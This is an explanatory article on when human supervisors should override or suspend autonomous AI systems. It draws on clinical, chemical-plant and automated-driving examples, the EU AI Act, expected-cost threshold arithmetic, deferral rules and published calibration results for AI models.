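# When human supervisors must override autonomous AI systems

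## What it means to override an AI system

An override is a human act that replaces, reverses or stops what an automated system is doing. The idea is older than modern AI, and researchers have spent decades studying how people take back control from machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It has become more pressing as AI systems move from giving advice to carrying out work. An autonomous AI system is one whose actions take effect unless a human steps in. Its supervisor is the person an organisation has assigned to watch it and given the power to intervene. Many laws and professional guidelines call for a supervisor, but few state when the supervisor must act.

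Medicine already uses such systems. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a program that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the program may withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. Suppose a nurse monitoring patients on a similar program sees that it has raised one man's dose three times in eight days. Each dose is within his doctor's limits, but he has written that he is eating less. If the program is wrong, his blood sugar could fall dangerously low, but if it is right and the nurse cuts the dose, his blood sugar will stay too high for longer. The program will send its next instruction in the morning unless the nurse intervenes.

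An operator at a hypothetical chemical plant faces a similar decision. An AI system controls the flow of raw material and cooling water to a reactor. During a night shift, the operator sees the temperature rising faster than in earlier batches, though still below the alarm level, while the system keeps feeding material in. The system may have found a more efficient method than the operators are used to, or a sensor may have failed. Closing the feed would ruin the batch but bring the reactor to a safe state, in which people can leave the process alone without causing harm. The nurse has no equivalent safe state, because withholding insulin is itself a treatment decision with its own risks.

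### Approving, watching and reviewing

Supervisors work in three main ways. Some review each proposed action and approve or reject it before it happens. Others watch actions as they happen and intervene when something looks wrong. A third group reviews finished actions, looks for patterns and corrects what it still can.

Approving and watching differ most when the supervisor does nothing. An action that needs approval doesn't happen, so a distracted supervisor delays a treatment. If the supervisor is only watching, the action goes ahead, even when the treatment is wrong.

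*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out a five-level scale of authority for clinical software. Software at A0 informs, and software at A1 advises. At A2 it prepares an order that a human must confirm, at A3 it acts within set bounds, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. The line between A2 and A3 depends on whether a human authorises the specific case before anything happens. The levels apply to a task and action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product, so one program could be at A2 for starting a drug and at A3 for small dose changes. Liu and Liu state explicitly that the scale does not establish that any system is safe to leave alone.

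Hospital rules may lag behind the software. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that advises, not for AI that updates a medication list while a human nominally supervises.

### One action or the whole system

An override can concern a single action, whereas suspension takes the system out of use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, illustrates both with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who finds an error changes the report for that patient. If errors form a pattern, a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions, inform the digital health team and report to the vendor.

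These acts require different evidence, and usually different people. One misread scan justifies correcting one report, but it rarely justifies withdrawing a tool that is right on most scans, since withdrawal also discards the tool's correct results and returns the work to staff. A radiologist who sees only a fraction of the scans may never notice a fault that is obvious in the totals, so Gaube and colleagues add a layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks. In the reactor case, closing the feed is an override, while keeping the plant under manual control until engineers have found the fault is a suspension.

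### The chain behind every override

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. An override therefore depends on four things happening in order:

1. A signal reaches the supervisor. The operator needs a current temperature reading, and the nurse needs to see the message about eating next to the dose. Other useful signals include outputs outside the expected range, broken domain rules and disagreement with a reliable outside benchmark.
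2. The supervisor interprets it. A fast rise in temperature may mean a runaway reaction, a faulty sensor or nothing at all. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until there is enough of it to warrant stepping in. Experience, prior beliefs and the expected cost of interfering all affect how much is enough.
3. The supervisor decides whether the risk justifies an override.
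4. The supervisor acts, and the act changes what happens. This takes permission, skill, a working control and enough time. A corrected dose that arrives after the injection is not an override in any useful sense.

If any step fails, the others are not enough. Speed threatens the last step. Vaidya (2026) points out in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that AI agents can complete several steps without human oversight, so a wrong decision may hurt a patient before a clinician can intervene. Unclear roles are another threat. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two formally designated overseers.

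A standard for overrides belongs in the third step. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene, and their definition of oversight lists professional judgment, established criteria and legal provisions as possible grounds for doing so. They leave each organisation to write those guidelines, which seems reasonable for a framework meant to cover both insulin delivery and air traffic control.

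### A power and a duty

A supervisor with the power to override an AI system may step in, but one with a duty to override it must step in under some circumstances, and does wrong by leaving the system alone.

The nurse plainly has the power to override the program, but whether the nurse also has a duty to do so depends on a rule that links what was visible on the screen to the action required, such as "phone the patient if the program raises the dose more than twice in a week". Such a rule needs a trigger, which is an observable event or measurement that calls for an override, and often a threshold, which is the level at which the trigger takes effect. Without either, employers and courts judge the supervisor after the event, when the outcome is known. Under negligence law, for example, courts compare what the supervisor did with what a competent practitioner would have done.

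A supervisor who has the power to override an AI system, but no stated duty to use it, cannot know beforehand whether inaction will count as a fault. There is still a decent case for granting only the power, because nobody can list every failure in advance and an experienced nurse may notice things that no written trigger covers. A duty to override without the power to do so is worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control.

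### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, employment and infrastructure. Article 14 governs how the provider, usually the developer, designs the system, and Article 26 governs the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it.

Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking and judging it oneself), and interpret the output correctly. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, point (d) adds the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, and point (e) adds the ability to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

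Every item on this list is an ability. The words "in any particular situation" allow an override at any time but never require one. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the matter, adds that this ability is hard to verify. A regulator can see that a hospital assigned and trained someone, but it is much harder to see whether that person could really overturn a bad output. Article 14 comes closest to specifying when a human must act in paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, which requires two people, with some exceptions, to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, that rule covers approval and does not tell a supervisor who is watching the system when to intervene.

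Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using an AI system, to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Under Article 26(2), they must also give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues' guidance for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A provider could write specific triggers for an override into its instructions, and a hospital would then have to follow them, but Article 14(4) does not oblige the provider to do so.

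The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains a duty to suspend a dangerous system, but only a power to override a wrong decision. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed. This threshold is loose because the Act borrows its notion of risk from product-safety law, where it means risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable.

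The gap matters because breaches of the high-risk obligations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, and In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* finds the Act unclear about the specific duties of organisations that use AI.

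None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Dennstädt and colleagues give, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to an insulin-dosing program sold in Europe as a medical device. Article 14 may not apply directly to every industrial machine, because the provisional deal of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

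### The American Medical Association's framework

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. On 13 October it released a framework for the clinical use of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

In a legal summary, Kallur quotes the framework's central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under this nonbinding framework, care providers should ask four questions: what clinical function the AI performs; what evidence shows that it can perform it and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under what oversight; and who is accountable for the outcome. Accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control,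 knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

Tying authority to evidence gives a hospital a reason to widen or narrow what a system may do as results come in, but it is less help to the nurse. Kallur's summary does not specify how much evidence justifies how much authority, how far performance must fall before a hospital withdraws authority, or what a clinician should do about one doubtful action by a system with a good record. Abu Dhabi's health regulator has left a similar gap for now. Its AI Clinician Framework, also from October 2026, calls for stronger evidence where the clinical scope is wider, and Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that later standards will set the thresholds.

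### Missed and needless overrides

Any threshold for overriding an AI system produces two kinds of error: missed overrides, where the supervisor leaves a wrong action in place, and needless overrides, where the supervisor replaces an action that was right.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The tool only advises, but the doctor faces the same choice as the supervisor of an autonomous system, which is whether to accept or override its output. If the tool is wrong and the doctor follows it, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the tool is right and the doctor overrides it, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

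Lowering the threshold for an override reduces missed overrides but tends to increase needless ones. Imagine that the insulin program makes 1,000 dose changes, of which 20 are wrong. With a low threshold, the nurse might step in on 18 of the 20 wrong changes but also on 98 of the 980 right ones, which leaves 2 missed overrides and 98 needless ones. With a higher threshold, the nurse might step in on only 10 of the wrong changes and 10 of the right ones, which leaves 10 of each error. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common when the system is rarely wrong. Better signals can reduce both kinds of error.

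Needless overrides also matter more as AI systems improve. The Hindustan Times article cites a study of MIRA, an autonomous diagnostic system, which reached 87.8% accuracy on 311 cases with simulated health records, against 78.1% for physicians. At those rates, a physician who overrode MIRA at every disagreement would lower the accuracy of the final diagnoses by almost ten percentage points. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor trigger for overriding a system that is more accurate than its supervisor. How much better the trigger must be depends on the harm each error does, which differs for the nurse and the operator. A needless override at the reactor loses a batch, while for the man on insulin, both a needless override and a missed one affect his health.

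## Calculating when an override is worth it

Disagreement with an AI system is by itself a poor reason to override it, so a supervisor needs a way to decide which disagreements to act on. One way is to compare the average harm an override would prevent with the average harm it would cause. Let p be the chance that the AI system's action is wrong and the supervisor's alternative is right. Let M be the harm avoided by correcting a wrong action, F the harm caused by replacing a right one, and c the loss from intervening at all, such as staff time or a stopped production line.

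An override then has an expected benefit of pM. Its expected cost is (1 − p)F plus c, which the supervisor incurs whether or not the AI system was right. The override is worth it when

pM > (1 − p)F + c

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (F + c) / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If missed and needless overrides do equal harm and intervening has no cost, the supervisor should act when the AI system is more likely wrong than right. If a missed override does nine times as much harm as a needless one, the threshold falls to 10%. A higher intervention cost, c, raises the threshold. In the second case, it doubles to 20% when c equals F. Once c reaches M, an override is never worthwhile. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the threshold for taking over from a robot depends, in the simplest case, only on the ratio of the human's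 switching cost to the robot's.

Doctors use the same arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and American courts use a related calculation, the Learned Hand formula, to judge negligence. The arithmetic is simplest for yes-or-no decisions, where either the supervisor or the AI system must be right if they disagree. With three or more possible actions, both may be wrong, so the supervisor needs a separate estimate of the chance that the AI system was right.

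### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and errs in 2% of them, while its supervisor would err in 6%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the supervisor is no more likely to err on the cases the AI system gets wrong. The AI system is wrong and the supervisor right in 188 cases (2% × 94%), and the reverse happens in 588 (98% × 6%). They therefore disagree in 776 cases, and the AI system is wrong in 24% of those.

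With c at zero, an override is therefore worthwhile only if M is more than about 3.1 times F (588 divided by 188). If c is half of F, M has to be more than about 5.2 times F. So a supervisor who errs three times as often as the AI system can still be right to override it, provided that missing a needed override is much worse than making a needless one. The reactor operator probably meets that condition, since a runaway reaction is far worse than a lost batch, but the nurse's case is less clear.

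People don't seem to make this calculation instinctively. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probability scores from an AI tool and knew they were well calibrated. Many still set aside confident predictions in favour of their own less accurate judgments.

Real disagreements can be far more lopsided than the invented ones. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past mammograms from one site. They simulated a policy under which no radiologist would read the lowest-risk scans. One cut-off removed three-quarters of the scans. Radiologists had originally recalled 5,944 of the women whose scans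 it removed, and 141 of them (2.4%) had cancer. By the override rule, siding with the radiologist is worthwhile only if finding one cancer justifies about 41 needless recalls. At a stricter cut-off, which removed 36% of the scans, that number rises to about 81. Both ratios may be acceptable, but a hospital has to decide that before it can say whether the radiologist should prevail.

The trade-off differs when the human cancels an AI recall instead of adding one. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past records of 45,602 women in the British screening programme to test replacing the second of two human readers with an AI tool. Pairs of human readers then settled the contested cases. The study's percentages imply that they cancelled about 3,900 recalls of women without cancer and about 117 recalls of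 women who had cancer or developed it within roughly three years. That is about 33 to 1, so the cancellations were worthwhile if losing one such detection is less than 33 times as bad as one needless recall.

The readers cancelled the AI tool's recalls of 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers; the rest were found later. The readers also had some reason to doubt the tool. Experts located the cancer on the scans of 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the tool had not marked the right place.

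### When the supervisor knows something the AI system does not

The 24% figure is an average over all disagreements, and a supervisor with extra information can do much better. The nurse has read a message saying that the patient is eating less. Suppose the insulin program cannot read such messages, and that they appear in half the cases where it is wrong but only a tenth of those where it is right. About 153 of the 776 disagreements in the example would then come with a message, and the program would be wrong in 94 of them, or just over 60%. Overriding the program in these cases would be worthwhile even if a missed override did only two-thirds as much harm as a needless one.

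In the other 623 disagreements, which came without a message, the program is wrong only 15% of the time, so M would have to be 5.6 times F to justify an override. A hospital whose rule was "override if you disagree and the patient reports a change the program has no data on" would catch half of the program's correctable errors with about a tenth of the needless overrides.

This only works if the error rate doesn't already account for the extra information. If the nurse's 6% error rate already reflects reading the messages, multiplying by their evidential weight counts them twice. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a standard method of merging human and AI predictions. When the human and the AI system rely on the same information, the merged prediction is too confident, even if the AI system's own probabilities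 were perfect.

### Pausing to find out

Supervisors often have a third choice, which is to hold the action while they learn more. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes this choice for doctors and derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test first between the two, and treats above the upper one. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the treatment's effects.

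Override decisions have the same structure. Let w be the loss from pausing, including any harm that builds up during the wait, and assume that c is negligible and that the check shows for certain whether to override. The expected loss is pM from leaving the action alone, (1 − p)F from overriding it, and w from pausing. Pausing has the smallest expected loss when p lies between w/M and 1 − w/F.

Suppose a runaway reaction would do as much damage as losing 100 batches. If the reactor operator can only let the feed run or close it, which loses the batch, the operator should close it once the chance of a runaway passes about 1%. If the operator can also hold the feed for ten minutes, which loses a tenth of a batch, they should hold it and check a second thermometer whenever the chance is between 0.1% and 90%.

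The range is so wide because the reactor can wait in a safe state, where delay does little harm. As w rises, the range narrows, and it vanishes when w reaches FM/(F + M), which is half of either harm when the two are equal. An unreliable check narrows it further. The nurse can phone the patient this evening with almost no harm from the delay, because the program will not send its next instruction until morning. Once a dose is due, a pause withholds insulin the man may need, and w grows every hour.

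### When the AI system applies the threshold

An AI system can also escalate doubtful cases to a human itself. The theory goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The system should decline when the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. Suppose an error causes a loss E, a human check causes a loss d, and the system's confidence in its best answer is q. A check is worth it when (1 − q)E > d. If the loss from an error is 20 times the loss from a check, the system should escalate every case in which its confidence is below 95%. This is the override rule with F set to zero, because it assumes that the loss from a check is fixed and that a check never makes matters worse.

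Human checks sometimes make matters worse, so a later line of research, learning to defer, takes the human's errors into account. In the basic version, which Nalisnick and colleagues derive, the system hands over a case when the human is more likely than the system to be right about it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that the case should be ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, not just ambiguous. Researchers have since extended the method to several experts and to experts who were not part of the system's training, according to the survey of earlier work in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

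*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) calculates when coordinators should offer a donated kidney outside the normal waiting-list order. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient, partly because they deteriorate while coordinators offer them down the list. Coordinators can skip the list for a kidney that is hard to place, but that is unfair to the patients at the top. The paper treats skipping the list needlessly as half as bad as risking a discard, so a kidney should leave the normal order if its chance of being accepted within the first 100 offers is below two-thirds.

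Their system uses two simple models, each of which computes a 99% confidence interval for the chance and recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If neither model recommends an action, or if they recommend opposite actions, the system defers. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the rest. The deferred cases seemed harder, since a more complex model was right on 70% of them, compared with 85% of the cases on which the two simple models agreed. But the study didn't test whether human experts would have decided the deferred cases better, because it sent those cases to the complex model instead of to people.

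Better modelling cannot ensure that a system escalates every case it should. Suppose an insulin program has an 80% chance of choosing the right dose, and nurses are right 75% of the time on cases with the same recorded data. The program will keep all of these cases. But suppose that in a third of them the nurse has just spoken to the patient and is right 95% of the time, while in the rest the nurse is right 65% of the time. The program should hand over that third, but its data cannot distinguish them from the others. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the human relies on information the system cannot observe, even the best deferral rule will usually send some cases to the wrong party. A hospital therefore cannot rely on escalation alone, because the program may never hand over the cases in which the nurse knows most.

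### How far to trust a system's confidence

These rules also require the system's confidence figures to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

Specialised systems can do well at identifying which cases need human review. The Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms. Verboom and colleagues used half the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI model decided a case alone only when it was certain, which happened in 38% of cases, and two radiologists read the rest. Recall and cancer detection rates were almost the same as when two radiologists read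 every scan. The researchers had to add a separate measure of uncertainty because the model's cancer probabilities were often overconfident.

Results for general-purpose language models are more mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester at 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

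Newer models differ in the direction of their errors as well as the size:

- On 100 open problems in geometric analysis, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted a 62% success rate and achieved 10%, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it stated about 98% confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, except when the evidence was buried in other material, where it was mildly overconfident.
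- On identifying the authors of anonymous texts, Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

When a model is overconfident, a confidence threshold can miss most of its errors. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical exam questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. The model gave at least 90% confidence to 93% of its answers, but only 86% of those were right. A hospital that escalated every answer below 90% confidence would have expected at most one in ten of the remaining answers to be wrong, but the actual rate was one in seven. It would have escalated only 57 of the model's 237 errors.

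Missing information may be the worst case, because that is when a human is most needed. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical questions and replaced it with "insufficient information". Some of the five models they tested, all older than GPT-6, still chose wrong answers with high confidence.

Overconfidence can be partly corrected. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a correction with a single adjustable number removed most of the calibration error in two open-weight models. A hospital can also ignore the system's stated confidence as a measure of accuracy and choose whatever cut-off gives acceptable accuracy on its own past cases. This approach depends on ranking, meaning whether the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.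 GPT-6 Sol ranked its answers fairly well, and the most confident half of its answers to the examination questions were 94% correct. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared it with Jev, a small model that was better calibrated on those questions but ranked its answers poorly on complex diagnostic cases. Even the most confident sixth of Jev's answers on those cases were wrong about a quarter of the time, a problem that changing the cut-off cannot fix.

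### Suspension as a statistical test

The decision to suspend a system depends on its overall error rate, so the evidence is a count of errors across many cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a serious error rate of 1% and finds eight serious errors in 300 cases. A system with a 1% error rate would make three on average, and would make eight or more by chance only about 1% of the time. The hospital can reasonably conclude that the system's error rate is higher than the 1% it agreed to accept.

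The interval method from the kidney study gives the same answer. With eight errors in 300 cases, the 99% confidence interval for the true error rate is 1.1% to 6.3%, entirely above the accepted 1%. With seven errors, the interval would start at 0.9%, and this test would not justify suspension, though the hospital would still have grounds for closer monitoring or tighter limits.

A test this strict rarely suspends a good system, but it often fails to protect patients from a bad one. If the true error rate were 2%, twice the accepted level, 300 cases would produce eight or more errors only about a quarter of the time. Lowering the trigger to six errors would catch such a system 56% of the time, but it would also suspend an acceptable one 8% of the time. Choosing between six and eight again means comparing M and F, where M is now the harm of leaving a bad system running and F is the harm of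 withdrawing a good one. Six seems the better trigger where staff can easily take over the work.

Repeated testing raises the number of false alarms. A hospital that applied the eight-error test to a new batch of 300 cases every month would have about a 13% chance of wrongly suspending an acceptable system within a year. It should set a stricter trigger for each test or use a method designed for continuous monitoring. The test also assumes that the errors are separate events. If one faulty glucose sensor produced all eight, the 1% calculation doesn't apply, though the hospital may still want to suspend the system until someone replaces the sensor.

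Small samples are even weaker evidence that a system is safe. If the hospital found no serious errors in 300 cases, the same 99% interval would still extend to 2.2%. Bringing the upper end below 1% would require more than 650 cases without a serious error, so a vendor's short trial may not justify giving a system more authority.

### Missing inputs

The override rule is simple, but few supervisors have the numbers to apply it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an older analysis of whether a person or a machine should handle a fault, lists the numbers required: the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the gains and losses from each outcome, and how often failures occur. Hospitals and plants seldom measure their supervisors' error rates, and AI developers often don't report calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as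 a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that recent model reports covered dozens of benchmarks but that none reported calibration.

Even a measured rate may not apply to the case in question. In the kidney study, the complex model was right about 85% of the time where both simple models recommended the same action, but only about 65% of the time where just one had high enough confidence to make a recommendation. Supervisors tend to see the hard cases, so a system's overall accuracy will probably overstate how often it is right when they disagree with it. The standard used to judge correctness can also be doubtful. Pollack and colleagues warn that past decisions record what people did, which is not always what they should have done. When they had an AI agent check their system's 113 rules against the medical literature, it proposed reversing eight.

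It is even harder to agree on values for the harms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the example of a student at risk of dropping out, where the harm of missing the dropout is known but the harm of an unnecessary intervention is not. The paper concludes that no threshold exists, so the model should report a probability and make no decision. That is too strict for a supervisor, who has to decide whether to override. Rough bounds are often enough. In the worked example, a nurse who is sure that a missed override is at least five times as harmful as a needless one can act without knowing the exact ratio, as long as intervening costs little. But the people affected may disagree even about the bounds. The hospital pays for the nurse's time, while the patient is harmed by a wrong dose, so they may prefer different thresholds.

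Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because supervisors and AI systems often look at the same data. Suppose the supervisor makes the same mistake in half of the AI system's errors. The overall error rates are still 2% and 6%, but the AI system alone is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and the supervisor alone in 500. When they disagree, the AI system is wrong 17% of the time instead of 24%, and an override is worthwhile only if M is more than five times F. The shared errors cause no disagreement, so the supervisor has no reason to question them.

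*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook this overlap and treat the AI system's output as fresh evidence. If the overlap is severe, relying on the AI system alone is the better choice as soon as it is more capable than the human. If the overlap is moderate, the AI system has to be more capable by some margin. So for the nurse, rechecking the glucose readings the program has already used will add little, but phoning the patient may add a great deal.

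## Intervention triggers in industry and transport

Process engineers estimate the probabilities and harms of failures before a plant starts up, because few operators could do so while a reactor is overheating. They list what could go wrong, judge how bad and how fast each failure would be, and set a temperature, pressure or level at which a person or a machine must act, so that the operator on shift only has to read a number. Vehicle regulators have taken a similar approach to self-driving cars, while aviation has a rule that forbids pilots to overrule one particular machine.

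### Control, alarm and trip

Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80°C and its vessel could rupture at 120°C. A plant would typically put three layers of protection between those temperatures.

In the first layer, the control system adjusts feed and cooling to keep the temperature near 80°C. An AI controller belongs in this layer. The operator may override it at any time, but no trigger requires them to.

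The second layer is an alarm, set at 90°C for example. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. For each alarm, engineers record the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, what the operator should do and how long they have. The entry for this one might read "close the feed, then check the cooling pump". This gives the operator a duty to override, with a trigger and a threshold, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not provide.

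The third layer is an automatic trip at 105°C, which closes the feed and fully opens the cooling. It falls under two international standards, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants. The trip must be independent enough of the control system that one failure doesn't disable both, so it normally has its own thermometer, logic and valve. Once it has acted, the reactor stays in its safe state until someone resets the trip. Staff can bypass a trip, for example during maintenance, but only with authorisation and substitute protection.

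The standards grade trips by how often they fail when needed. A trip at safety integrity level 1 fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, and at level 2 between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Suppose the control system lets the temperature run away once in ten years, the operator mishandles one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. The vessel then reaches a dangerous temperature about once in 10,000 years. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the three layers fail independently, which they would not if they all relied on the same thermometer and it was faulty.

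IEC 61511 also limits how much engineers may rely on the first layer, the control system. Unless that system meets the safety standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than about once every eleven years. The same limit applies to an AI controller with an excellent trial record, which seems right because a short trial can show little about rare errors.

### Whether a human has time to act

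An alarm is a sensible trigger for a human only if the human can finish the job. The condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time for the act to take effect < time until harm

Process safety time is the period between a failure and the harm it would cause. The operator has only part of that time to respond, because the alarm may sound well after the failure begins. To save the batch, the operator has only until the trip at 105°C, not the rupture at 120°C.

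Suppose the temperature rises by 1°C a minute after the alarm, which gives the operator 15 minutes before the trip. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, five to work out the cause and two to close the feed, and the reactor needs another three to stop heating up. That makes 11 minutes, so the condition holds with four minutes to spare. It would fail if the operator needed ten minutes to work out the cause, so engineers should plan for a slow response rather than an average one.

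If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, the operator has seven and a half minutes to do a job that takes 11. The trip still works in time. If it takes 12 seconds to sense the temperature and close the valve, and the reactor again needs three minutes to respond, the temperature peaks at about 111°C. It would reach 120°C before the reactor responded only if it rose by more than about 4.7°C a minute. A plant that relied on the operator alone at 2°C a minute would be making them responsible for a job they could not finish in time.

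The plant could instead sound the alarm earlier. For an 11-minute response to a 2°C rise, it would have to sound at 83°C, only three degrees above normal. Ordinary batches would probably set it off often, and too many false alarms make operators more likely to miss a real one. An alarm based on how fast the temperature rises is more selective. If it sounded whenever the temperature climbed faster than 1.5°C a minute, the night-shift operator who sees an unusually fast rise below the alarm level would have a definite instruction to act.

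### Takeover requests in automated cars

A driver on a motorway has seconds, not minutes, to take over from an automated system. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system has primary control and the driver may attend to something else. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version of the regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

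The driver must also be in the seat, belted and available, the weather must be suitable, and the system must have passed its self-check. If any of these conditions lapses, the system generally has to issue a takeover request at once (the regulation's term is "transition demand"). This is a form of escalation with a fixed trigger. If the driver doesn't respond, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or vibration. It keeps driving, and it shuts off any film or other entertainment on its own screens.
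2. Within 4 seconds the warning intensifies, with vibration if the car is moving.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car won't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

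After a severe failure, the car may skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and then needs at least 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. If it doesn't slow down while it waits for the driver, it travels more than half a kilometre after the request. The system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit. It issues the request for an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, when it detects the event.

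If a load falls off a truck 100 metres ahead, a human could not take over in time. The regulation therefore requires the system to make an emergency manoeuvre itself when only braking at 5 m/s² or more would avoid a collision. As in the chemical plant, the machine handles fast problems and leaves slow ones to a human.

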